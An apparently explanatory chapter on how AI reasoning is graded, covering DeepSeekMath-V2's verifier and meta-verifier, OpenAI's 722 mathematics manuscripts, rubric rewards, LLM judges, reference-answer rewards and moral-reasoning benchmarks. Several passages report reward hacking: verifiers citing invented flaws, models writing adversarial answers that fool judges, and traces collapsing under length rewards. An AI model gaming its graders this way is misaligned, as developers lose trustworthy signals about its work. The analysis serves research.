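Later the same year, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to write proofs in ordinary language and to judge them. They began with the judge, which they call the verifier. It reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution, and writes an analysis that lists any flaws. It then scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound overall but has minor errors or gaps, or 0 if it has a fatal flaw.

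The team collected 17,503 problems from an olympiad website, had an earlier model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample. If the experts' score is *s* and the verifier's is *s*′, the verifier earned

$$R_{\text{format}} \times \big(1 - |s' - s|\big),$$

where the format term is 1 if the analysis follows the required layout and 0 if it doesn't.

This is outcome supervision of the grader, and it has the usual weakness. Suppose a proof deserves 0 because it divides by zero. A verifier that overlooks the division, invents some other mistake and gives a score of 0 gets the full reward. To prevent this, the team trained a "meta-verifier" to judge whether the flaws in an analysis are real and justify the score. It learned from experts who had graded analyses as 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier's new reward was

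$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}},$$

where the score term is 1 − |*s*′ − *s*| as before. Because the terms multiply, an analysis that the meta-verifier grades 0 earns nothing even if its score is right. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 and the scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier itself measured that quality, however, so the figure may partly reflect the verifier learning to satisfy it.

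The model that writes the proofs is called the generator. At first it behaved like the models in *Proof or Bluff?* and tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore made it write an assessment of each proof, in the same form as the verifier's analyses, and rewarded both parts:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times \big(0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{score}} R_{\text{meta}}\big).$$

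Here the proof term is the verifier's score for the proof. The score term measures how close the generator's own score comes to the verifier's, and the meta term is the quality of its assessment. The formula gives these rewards for a response in the right format:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, with a good assessment | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
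| 0.5 | 0.5, with a good assessment | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 to 0.50 |
| 0 | 0, with a good assessment | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A generator gets no reward for claiming that a worthless proof succeeds and 0.24 for admitting that it fails, but it gains far more by repairing the proof. The rewards depend on the verifier's scores, though, so an incorrect proof that the verifier accepts as correct gets the same reward as a correct one.

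As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training examples. To label them, the team had the verifier analyze each proof several times and used repeated meta-verification to confirm or reject the flaws it reported. If meta-verification confirmed enough of the analyses that gave a proof its lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed no flaws, the proof received a 1. The team sent the remaining proofs to experts or discarded them. This procedure replaced human labeling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and the team reports that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments in spot checks.

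Repeated attempts help only with flaws that the verifier can sometimes detect. The chance that 64 attempts all miss a flaw is less than one in a million if the verifier detects it 20% of the time, but 53% if it detects it 1% of the time. If every attempt misses a proof's flaw, the proof gets a label of 1, and the next verifier learns to accept that kind of flaw.

For the hardest contests, the model wrote 64 proofs of each problem and checked each proof 64 times. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. Human experts graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and four and part of a fifth at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. When it failed to solve a problem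 fully, it could usually identify what was wrong with its proof.

Other results in the paper were judged less independently. DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 of the team's own problems, but the judge was the team's final verifier, and the generator had been trained to satisfy a related verifier. It is also unclear from the contest results how much the training method contributed, because DeepSeekMath-V2 had a newer base model than the models in *Proof or Bluff?*, was tested on different problems and used much more computing power per problem. Seed-Prover, a system that writes formal proofs, also solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, so the two approaches were about equally successful in that contest.

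### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Known solutions help a marker grade contest problems, but research problems don't have them, and only a few specialists may be able to follow an attempted proof. OpenAI acknowledges in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of such proofs is hard to establish without expert review. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026), the company published ten results with Lean proofs and took responsibility for their correctness.

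On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of related results. An unreleased model wrote them after OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data, not polished papers.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a complete Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* gives a lower figure, 127 of the 372 problems, or about 34%. The two counts may come from different days, since OpenAI has said it will add more Lean proofs as they become available. Leech and colleagues also noted on October 10 that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems.

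The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and that the other two relied on the same construction. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, all three came from the group without Lean proofs. That is what we would expect if formal checking works, although one sign error is only one case. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* describes revisions to proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

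OpenAI accepts that some of the results without Lean proofs could be wrong. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company has promised to publish corrections as new versions and keep the old ones public. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about how to release the work, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says the group has not endorsed the findings. Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician quoted by Infobae, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. He also expects errors in some proofs, possibly serious ones, and worries mainly about the half without Lean proofs. Many of the papers are over 100 pages long, so expert review could take years.

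Even a result with a Lean proof can cause confusion. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, along with a Lean version. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean version doesn't correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the problem is solved, but the Lean check doesn't show that the written argument is correct.

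On October 26, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. The company has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it, so other mathematicians cannot yet grade it.

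### Valid proofs and valuable ones

Two valid proofs of the same theorem can differ in how much a reader learns from them. For example, the sum of the first *n* odd numbers is *n*², so 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. One proof checks that the formula holds for *n* = 1, then shows that adding the next odd number, 2*n* + 1, turns *n*² into (*n* + 1)². Another starts with a single dot and adds an L-shaped border of 3 dots, then 5, then 7, so that each border completes a larger square. Lean would accept a formal version of either, but many readers would say that only the picture shows them why the theorem is true.

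Infobae quotes Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University, who called some of OpenAI's manuscripts "AI garbage". A mathematician at Monash University writes in Superinteressante's *"Matematicalipse"?* that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favorite problems and found it incomprehensible. She also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and its response described one of the prominent results as a serious hallucination. She doesn't report whether the result was wrong, so the response is weak evidence against it.

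A proof that nobody understands can still be useful. If Lean has accepted it and someone has checked the statement, other mathematicians can safely use the theorem in their own work. They are like the user who needs the prime factors of 1,001 and doesn't care how the model found them.

But mathematicians often want more from a proof than to know that the theorem is true. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, published an open letter that more than 8,000 colleagues have since signed. According to Hindustan Times's summary, they warned that AI companies that use open problems as benchmarks could shut down lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. Lakatos's history of the polyhedron formula supports part of their worry, because work on the formula's proofs also changed the concept of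 a polyhedron. A grader who only checks proofs against fixed definitions would give no credit for that change.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is more enthusiastic about the release but also sees much of its value in the ideas. One new result is an algorithm for the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing. For an input of size *n*, standard methods take a number of steps proportional to *n* log *n*, and the new one raises the logarithm to a power just below 1. For any realistic input, this shrinks the logarithmic factor by far less than one part in a billion. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) doesn't expect anyone to use the algorithm in practice soon. He thinks mathematicians who understood the new ideas behind such results could do many other things with them, some practical. He adds that this is a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are happy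 to leave understanding and applying the ideas to AI as well.

A validity check also doesn't cover where the ideas came from. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results from August build on ideas in recent papers without properly citing them. Those proofs could be valid and still misrepresent what was new. The October papers may be better, since Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the ones he looked at cite other authors more carefully.

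A proof's validity doesn't show whether the question was worth asking. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspect the model posed some of the questions itself, because they are so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. OpenAI didn't answer when Scientific American asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model also did some of the work that isn't calculation, which the Lean proofs don't grade.

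People can grade proofs, but it takes time. When an OpenAI model disproved a long-standing conjecture about distances between points in the plane, outside mathematicians checked the proof and, according to OpenAI, wrote a companion paper explaining the argument and why the result matters. Repeating this for 372 groups of results would take far more work than running Lean on them.

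## How are open-ended answers graded without an answer key?

Lean can check a proof because mathematicians have agreed on the rules of inference. No such rules exist for judging advice to someone deciding whether to move her father to a care home. A developer who wants to train a model to give such advice still has to score each answer numerically, and the main methods all base that score on a proxy for the answer's quality.

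| Method | What the grader uses | Proxy standard |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | A list of criteria for the answer | How many of the criteria the answer meets |
| Model judge | Another model's rating or comparison | The judge's opinion |
| Reference answer | One good answer to each question | How probable the trace makes that answer |
| Criteria for the reasoning | Experts' list of what good reasoning includes | How many of the criteria the trace meets |
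| Opposing views | A challenge to the model's first position | How the model responds to the challenge |

### Rubrics

With a rubric, a model judge doesn't have to decide whether an answer is good. It answers a series of smaller questions, such as whether the advice mentions a particular danger. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned the results into a reward for training. Let *w*ⱼ be the weight of criterion *j*, and let *c*ⱼ be 1 if answer *y* to question *x* meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

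$$R(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, however long the rubric is. A rubric with the single criterion "the answer matches the key" gives the usual RLVR reward.

Ideally, experts would write the criteria for every question. Few such rubrics existed in medicine and science, so Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o and o3-mini write them for about 40,000 questions. Given a reference answer, the models wrote at least seven criteria per question and labeled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The researchers weighted essential criteria at 1.0, important ones at 0.7, optional ones at 0.3 and pitfalls at 0.9. An answer earns the 0.9 by avoiding the mistake the pitfall describes.

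One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood. Two essential criteria are to calculate the full correction as 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 units and to recommend about 150 units. An important criterion is to explain why the doctor should start with only part of the full amount.

Much of this rubric is an answer key split into separate criteria, which seems common in the data. About half of the medical questions concern diagnosis, and only 1.9% concern medical ethics. The experiment is therefore mostly evidence about questions that have good answers a program can't easily check, and weaker evidence about questions like the woman's.

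Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10. The single rating did better overall than the weighted sum, but it is harder to see how the judge reached it. In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,500 questions from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and tested it on 1,000 others. The rubric versions in the table all use the single rating.

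| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating, no rubric or reference | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model that saw no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by a model that saw the reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric by people | 34.8% |

Rubrics that a model wrote from a reference answer worked about as well as rubrics written by people and were much cheaper, but someone still had to supply good reference answers. Showing the judge a reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points, and turning the reference into a rubric added another 4.2. The weakest rubric method beat the judge with a reference answer by only 0.3 points, which doesn't support the paper's claim that it was clearly better.

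The weights made little difference. In a related test, the model scored 37.2% with the full rubrics, 38.8% without the importance labels, and 37.2% without the pitfall criteria. Using only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models write poor pitfall criteria because it is hard to anticipate how an answer will go wrong.

In the main experiment, the best rubric method beat the judge without a rubric by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench. But GPT-4o mini graded the answers in both training and testing, so part of the gain may come from the model learning what this judge accepts. The advantage was 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test that doesn't depend on a judge's preferences.

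Later work changes who writes the rubrics or how developers use them. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) uses feedback from subject experts. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study in which combining checkable rewards for closed questions with rubric rewards for open ones worked better than using either alone.

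### A poor answer with a perfect score

Suppose a developer writes a four-item rubric, using the weights from *Rubrics as Rewards*, to grade two answers that advise the woman about her father.

Answer A says that leaving the gas on is dangerous, that her father's wish to die at home deserves respect, and that caring for him must be a strain on her. It ends by telling her to weigh all this and do what feels right. Answer B suggests replacing the gas stove with an electric one that switches itself off, and trying daily visits from a carer for a month. It explains that this would respect his wish for as long as he can live at home safely, and describes the signs that would mean he no longer can.

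| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discusses the danger from the gas | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Takes the father's wish into account | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions the strain on the daughter | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Avoids false medical or legal claims | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **2.9/2.9 = 1.00** | **2.6/2.9 = 0.90** |

Answer A gets full marks for repeating what the woman already knew. Answer B is far more useful but loses a tenth of the reward. This small difference could have a large effect in training. If these were the only two answers in a GRPO group, A would get an advantage of +1 and B would get −1, the same advantages as if B had earned nothing.

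If the developer added a fifth criterion, "recommends a specific next step", with a weight of 1.0, A would score 0.74 and B would score 0.92. But a model could get the full reward again by adding "talk to his doctor" to Answer A. Each criterion is met when an answer contains a particular element, so the scores don't measure how well the answer weighs the considerations, which is what the woman asked about.

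A single overall rating could avoid this problem, because a judge that reads the whole answer might notice that A is empty. But the grade would then depend more on the judge's own opinion, which the rubric was supposed to replace.

### Judges that learn on mathematics

If the grade is going to depend on a judge's opinion, developers can try to train a better judge. An older approach is to train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. Such a model usually returns a number without writing any reasoning. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, instead used a reasoning model as the judge. Their method trains the judge first, following an earlier recipe called *J1*, and then uses it to train another model:

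1. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, writes 16 solutions to each of many mathematics problems.
2. A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, labels the solutions right or wrong.
3. The judge, a 32-billion-parameter model, reads a solution, reasons about it and gives a score. It earns 1 if the score matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. The small model writes solutions to new problems, and the judge's scores become its rewards.

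The third step is outcome supervision of the judge. According to *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026), this is the dominant way to train judges, and it gives no direct guidance on which criteria a judge should choose or how to weigh them. There are often only two possible verdicts, so a correct one is weak evidence that the judge reasoned well.

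Aggarwal and colleagues tested the method on 3,000 problems whose answers are hard for a simple program to check. The judge didn't see reference answers. The table gives the small model's average score on five mathematics competitions.

| Source of the rewards | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 35.2% |
| Best reward model without written reasoning | 36.1% |
| The small model judging its own solutions | 38.8% |
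| GPT-OSS-120B, no training as a judge | 41.3% |
| 32-billion-parameter judge, before training | 41.9% |
| 32-billion-parameter judge, after training | 43.4% |

The method works well in mathematics, where it beat training on easier problems with an answer key and a checking program, which reached 39.6%. But most of the gain came from using a large reasoning model as the judge, and training the judge added 1.5 points.

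*Unified Post-Training via On-Policy-Trained Language Model as a Reward Model*, a summary by members of the Facebook Research team, stresses that the judge has to be stronger than the model it grades. When the team trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to judge its own solutions, its rewards were no better than before. Training a 32-billion-parameter judge on another model's solutions made it more accurate on those solutions but didn't improve the small model's results.

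For open-ended requests, the judge compares answers in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time. If the small model writes eight answers, there are 28 pairs. The judge reads each pair in both orders, which takes 56 comparisons, and an answer's reward is its average score over the 14 comparisons that include it. A version that needs less compute picks one answer at random and compares the other seven only with that one, which takes 14 comparisons in total.

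Aggarwal and colleagues trained the small model on 1,000 real user requests in this way. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4o chooses between the model's answers and a standard set, its win rate rose from 39.2% to 49.2%. On a set of creative-writing requests, it rose from 6.9% to 14.7%, slightly below the 15.8% achieved with an older kind of reward model.

These results don't show that learning to judge mathematics makes a model a better judge of advice or stories. A figure caption lists the judge for open-ended requests as the trained 32-billion-parameter model, but the detailed results list it as the untrained 1.7-billion-parameter model. If the detailed results are right, the small model improved by comparing its own answers, without training on mathematics. Other models decided which answers counted as better, so the experiment measured agreement between judges, not the quality of the advice.

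### Rewarding a trace for predicting a good answer

Some questions come with a good answer that no program can use as an answer key. For example, a social worker might have written a thoughtful reply to a woman, but another reply could be just as good and share hardly any words with it. Two recent methods measure whether the model's reasoning makes the known good answer more probable, instead of comparing replies.

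The model first writes a trace *z* for question *x*. The training program then puts the reference answer after the trace and reads off the probability the model gives to each of its tokens. If the answer has *T* tokens *y*₁ to *y*_T, these probabilities are

$$c_i = \pi(y_i \mid x, z, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

The model doesn't have to write the reference answer, so this step is cheap. In *NOVER* (2025), it takes about 5% of the training time. *NOVER* combines the probabilities into a score called reasoning perplexity, which is lower when the reference answer is more probable:

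$$P = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T\,N}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log c_i\right), \qquad N = \max(1,\ 1 + \log L).$$

*L* is the length of the trace in tokens. The program ranks the traces for each question by *P*. For open-ended tasks, the best of eight traces gets a reward of 1, the next gets 0.875, and so on down to 0.125. For tasks with an objectively correct answer, only the best trace gets a reward.

The correction for length can rank a longer trace higher even when it makes the answer no more probable. Suppose two traces give the reference answer's tokens a typical probability of 0.2, but one trace has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000. The shorter trace scores 1.33 and the longer one scores 1.23, where lower is better. A second reward partly offsets the longer trace's advantage by giving a trace credit for each other trace that is both longer and worse.

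*NOVER* reports results on seven datasets, including science questions, social situations, stories and translation. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 31.1% before training, 38.9% after learning to imitate the reference answers, and 47.3% after training with the new reward. The method made good use of a few thousand examples. The model's score on stories rose from 24.2% to 50.8%, but a version of the same model given broad, conventional training in following instructions scored 67.7%.

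Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Native Reasoning Models*, make a trace earn its reward by doing better than no trace at all. Their method, Native Reasoning Training, first calculates the score *f* of the reference answer with an empty trace. The reward for trace *z* is

$$R'(z) = \max\big(0,\ f(c_1, \dots, c_T) - f(c_1^{\text{empty}}, \dots, c_T^{\text{empty}})\big).$$

GRPO's usual adjustment then compares the rewards of several traces for the same question. The choice of *f* matters because most words in an answer are easy to predict. For example, if the reference answer is "Ask for an assessment" and each word is one token, only the last word is hard to predict.

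| | Ask | for | an | assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty trace | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Helpful trace | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

The trace makes the one informative word four times as probable, but the simple average is 0.725 in both rows, so the reward is 0. A trace that made only the easy words slightly more probable would get a higher reward. Wang and colleagues cite this weakness as a cause of collapse in earlier methods, where models learned to write trivial traces or none.

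They tried two remedies. One is the geometric mean, the *T*th root of the product of the probabilities, which is low if any word is improbable. In the example, it rises from 0.46 to 0.62, so the helpful trace scores 0.16. The other is to give more weight to words that were improbable with an empty trace. If each word's weight is 1/*c*ᵢ, with *c*ᵢ taken from the first row, the weighted sum rises from 4 to about 6.8. All of the increase comes from "assessment", since the three easy words slightly lower the sum.

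Wang and colleagues trained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 200,000 questions with answers but no reasoning traces. They report that this worked better than imitation and earlier methods of this kind, with the largest gains on complex reasoning.

Both methods reward the trace without measuring whether it is sound. A trace containing "most advisers suggest an assessment first" could make the reference answer very probable without giving a reason for it. A careful trace that leads to different but equally good advice could make the reference answer less probable and receive less reward. The reward also doesn't depend on the answer the model itself would have written. The proxy is closeness to one person's answer, which is less of a problem for a science question than for a moral dilemma.

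### Expert criteria for moral reasoning

*MOREBENCH* (2025) grades the reasoning and allows different conclusions. It is a benchmark of 1,000 moral dilemmas for evaluating finished models, not training them. In about 59% of the scenarios, the model advises a person, for example on whether to eat a friend's unappealing meal. In the rest, the model must decide how to act itself, for example as a research agent that could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

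The team recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, most of them with doctorates. For each dilemma, an expert wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning, and a second expert reviewed them. The weights run from +3 for something critically important to −3 for something critically harmful. A trace satisfies a negative criterion by avoiding the fault it describes. As the paper explains the score, a perfect trace gets 100 and the worst possible trace gets 0:

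$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_j |p_j|\, s_j}{\sum_j |p_j|},$$

where *p*ⱼ is the weight of criterion *j*, and *s*ⱼ is 1 if the trace satisfies it and 0 if it doesn't. GPT-OSS-120B judged the traces of 14 models on 500 of the dilemmas. The table shows the share of criteria they satisfied, without weights.

| What the criteria cover | Share of all criteria | Average of 14 models | Lowest to highest |
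|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying what matters in the case | 38.6% | 52.7% | 32.1–69.1% |
| Reasoning clearly | 13.1% | 53.6% | 32.1–71.0% |
| Weighing considerations against each other | 24.2% | 47.9% | 26.9–65.1% |
| Helping the person decide what to do | 16.1% | 50.1% | 27.0–71.1% |
| Avoiding harmful or illegal advice | 7.9% | 81.1% | 72.0–85.5% |

The averages in the paper's text are somewhat lower than those in its results table, but the pattern is the same. Models were best at avoiding harm and worst at weighing considerations against each other, which is what the woman most needs. The high harm-avoidance scores are probably the least impressive, since a trace that gives no advice can earn one.

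The largest model did not have the highest overall score in any of the five model families. Claude Opus 4.1 met only 32.3% of the criteria for helping the person decide, compared with 71.1% for GPT-5-mini. In one case, Claude's trace included a plan to give a balanced analysis of several ethical frameworks but no concrete solution.

One reason may be that smaller models tend to write longer traces, which have more chances to satisfy a criterion. The researchers therefore report a corrected score, which multiplies the original by 1,000 and divides by the average length in characters. With this correction, the largest model came first in four of the five families. But the correction is severe. A model that scores 60 with traces of 3,000 characters falls to 20, well behind a model that scores 40 with 1,000 characters, even though some dilemmas may need the longer traces.

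The scores had almost no relation to results in mathematics, code or general knowledge, or to users' preferences. The correlations ranged from −0.25 to 0.22, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was strong in mathematics and programming contests, scored lowest on weighing considerations.

This suggests that training on tasks with answer keys doesn't automatically improve moral reasoning, but doesn't prove it. With only 14 models, a measured correlation of 0.2 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7. For closed models, the researchers usually had only a summary of the trace, so a low score could be partly due to what the summary left out.

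To test whether the benchmark's rubrics favored one side, experts wrote two good pieces of reasoning with opposite conclusions for each of 30 dilemmas. The average scores for the two sides were 0.53 and 0.55, so the rubrics didn't noticeably favor either. The rubrics also separated reasoning that experts had deliberately written to be good, mediocre or poor. A grader can therefore tell better moral reasoning from worse without deciding the dilemma, at least when the quality differs as much as it did in the experts' examples.

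The criteria still reflect the views of the people who wrote them. A second reviewer reduces the influence of any one expert, but nearly three quarters of the 53 experts were men, and most lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. A different group might have put more weight on what a family owes an elderly parent, for instance.

### Reasoning against opposing views

A model could meet most of the expert criteria by listing familiar considerations. Challenging the model shows whether it can use them. *Evaluating LLM Reasoning Beyond Correctness and CoT* (2025) introduces a framework for this purpose called SIEV, based on the philosophical pattern of thesis, antithesis and synthesis. The thesis is an initial position, the antithesis contradicts it, and the synthesis is an attempt to resolve the conflict.

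The model might first advise the woman to move her father. The opposing view could be that he made his wish clear when he was well, and that dementia doesn't cancel it. SIEV looks for three qualities in what follows:

- **Coherence:** the argument doesn't contradict itself from one step to the next.
- **Adaptability:** the model revises its view when it meets a serious objection, instead of repeating its first position.
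- **Integration:** the final view reconciles the two positions and doesn't just split the difference.

Advising the woman to move her father for half of each week would be a poor synthesis, because it would upset him and still leave him in danger on the other days. Answer B is better because it explains when his wish should decide the matter and when his safety should.

The published results come from the GSM word problems and MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. *Evaluating LLM Reasoning Beyond Correctness and CoT* reports that GPT-5-chat's GSM score drops by more than 40 points out of 100 when the grade depends on this process instead of the answer alone.

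A loss of that size is hard to interpret in mathematics. If a model has correctly answered 90 to the pens problem and someone argues for 96, it should explain the mistake and keep its answer, because the objection contains nothing to integrate. The framework fits open-ended questions better, but the grader has to decide whether the objection was serious enough to justify a change of view. Otherwise, the grader could mistake a model that gives in to every objection for an adaptable one, or consider a model stubborn when it was right to hold firm.

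### Agreement with people and known biases

Developers usually defend these graders by showing that they agree with people. For *MOREBENCH*, two experts independently checked whether answers from three models met the criteria. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.75. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, so if two people would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.75 means they agreed 87.5% of the time.

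The researchers then compared model judges with one expert's verdicts on 7,176 pairs of answers and criteria. They used F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that falls when a judge misses criteria an answer meets or credits criteria it doesn't meet. In the group of answers where each judge did worst, GPT-5 scored 77.5 and GPT-OSS-120B scored 76.3. The test cost $156.12 with GPT-5 and $1.91 with GPT-OSS-120B, so they chose GPT-OSS-120B.

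Gunjal and colleagues gave judge models of several sizes a doctor-approved answer and a deliberately altered version of it. Seeing a rubric helped judges of every size prefer the original, and helped the smaller ones most. Choosing between two honest attempts at advice is probably harder than spotting a deliberate change.

This agreement is only about whether an answer meets each criterion. An expert and a model judge could agree completely that Answer A meets all four criteria, and the rubric would rank it above Answer B even if B gave better advice. To find out whether a rubric measures good advice, researchers have to compare its scores with experts' opinions of the whole answer, or with how the advice worked out.

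A grader that usually agrees with people may still make a model worse when used for training. Aggarwal and colleagues asked graders whether two mathematical expressions were equivalent in 168 difficult cases, chosen because two other graders had disagreed on them. One grader agreed with people 82.7% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B agreed 95.2% of the time, though both would probably agree more often on ordinary cases. The researchers then used each grader's verdicts as rewards to train a model that had averaged 13.3% on their tests. Its average fell to 9.5% with the first grader and rose to 31.8% with GPT-OSS-120B.

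Several biases are well known:

- **Position:** a judge's choice between two answers can depend on which one comes first. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) handles this by judging each pair twice with the order reversed and averaging the results. This balances the bias without making the judge any better at telling the answers apart.
- **Length:** longer answers tend to get higher scores. In the AlpacaEval experiment, the small model's win rate rose by 10.0 points, but only by 6.4 points after a correction for length. About a third of the apparent improvement was therefore linked to longer answers.
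- **What the judge can't see:** a judge that reads only the final answer gives the model no reason to keep its reasoning useful.

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a model for Indian languages, describes an extreme case of the last problem. The developers trained the model against a judge that wasn't given its reasoning, and added a reward for the shortest trace. The average trace shrank from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's score improved. A gentler version of the length reward, which discouraged traces that were too short as well as too long, still cut the reasoning by 60% and lowered the model's AIME score by more than 25 points. Mixing in checkable rewards didn't help, unlike in the study in the survey of rubrics. The developers also compared their judge only with labels from other models, not with the preferences of people who speak the languages.

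Models can also learn to exploit a judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained models against small judges and had a stronger judge grade the results. Training against judges that gave verdicts without reasoning led to severe reward hacking, which the stronger judge could detect. Models trained against reasoning judges scored very well with the stronger judge, but they did so by writing adversarial answers that fooled both judges. An answer key or a proof assistant could have exposed this in mathematics, but for advice, somebody would have had to read the answers.

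## Is grading by outcome justified for open-ended tasks?

A reader of the model's advice to the woman about her father can grade the recommendation (the answer's verdict), the argument for it, or the trace the model wrote beforehand. Strictly speaking, outcome grading of an open-ended task means grading only the verdict. But people who defend outcome grading for essays, research or advice often mean grading the whole finished answer, including its argument, without asking how the author arrived at it. Markers grade olympiad proofs this way, and it is much easier to defend than grading the verdict alone.

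### Can experts recognize good work?

Referees for a philosophy journal usually know little about how an author came to write a paper, but they can judge whether it is good. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith thinks analytic philosophers agree reasonably well about what counts as good work, such as a new argument or a forceful objection, but much less about the answers to the big questions. He still sees the remaining disagreement as a reason for pessimism.

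If he is right, experts can grade a philosophical essay without its author's notes. But they grade it by reading the argument, so his claim supports grading the finished answer but not grading the verdict alone.

MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a test of such judgments in AI research. Peter Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, GPU access and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote the two papers then judged whether the agents' work was good enough to publish. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues' own paper, reports that the graders rejected both results. Having worked on the same questions probably helped the graders see weaknesses, but it may also have made them favor their own approach.

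Experts may also rely on knowing what kind of author they are reading. Carlsmith gives the example of a police investigator who believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because Bob probably couldn't invent a story that good. The same story from a superintelligent suspect would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a careful discussion of objections in a human's paper usually means that the author thought about them. A model can produce the same text without having thought about them, so a referee's experience with human papers may be a poor guide to judging a model's paper.

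Whether experts can recognize good work also depends on the task. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) separates "crisp" tasks, which have clear criteria, from "fuzzy" ones, which don't. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to grade. For example, people can tell whether a photo contains a bus, even if they can't say exactly how they know. On other fuzzy tasks, human judgment is systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, despite a lack of evidence for it, so a panel of them would have agreed on the wrong grade.

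### Outcomes that arrive late

Some open-ended questions eventually get an answer. Anyone can check a forecast of next year's unemployment rate once the figure is published. Developers don't always have to wait. For example, if a model's training data end in December 2025, a developer can ask it about events that have already happened in 2026 and score the answers immediately.

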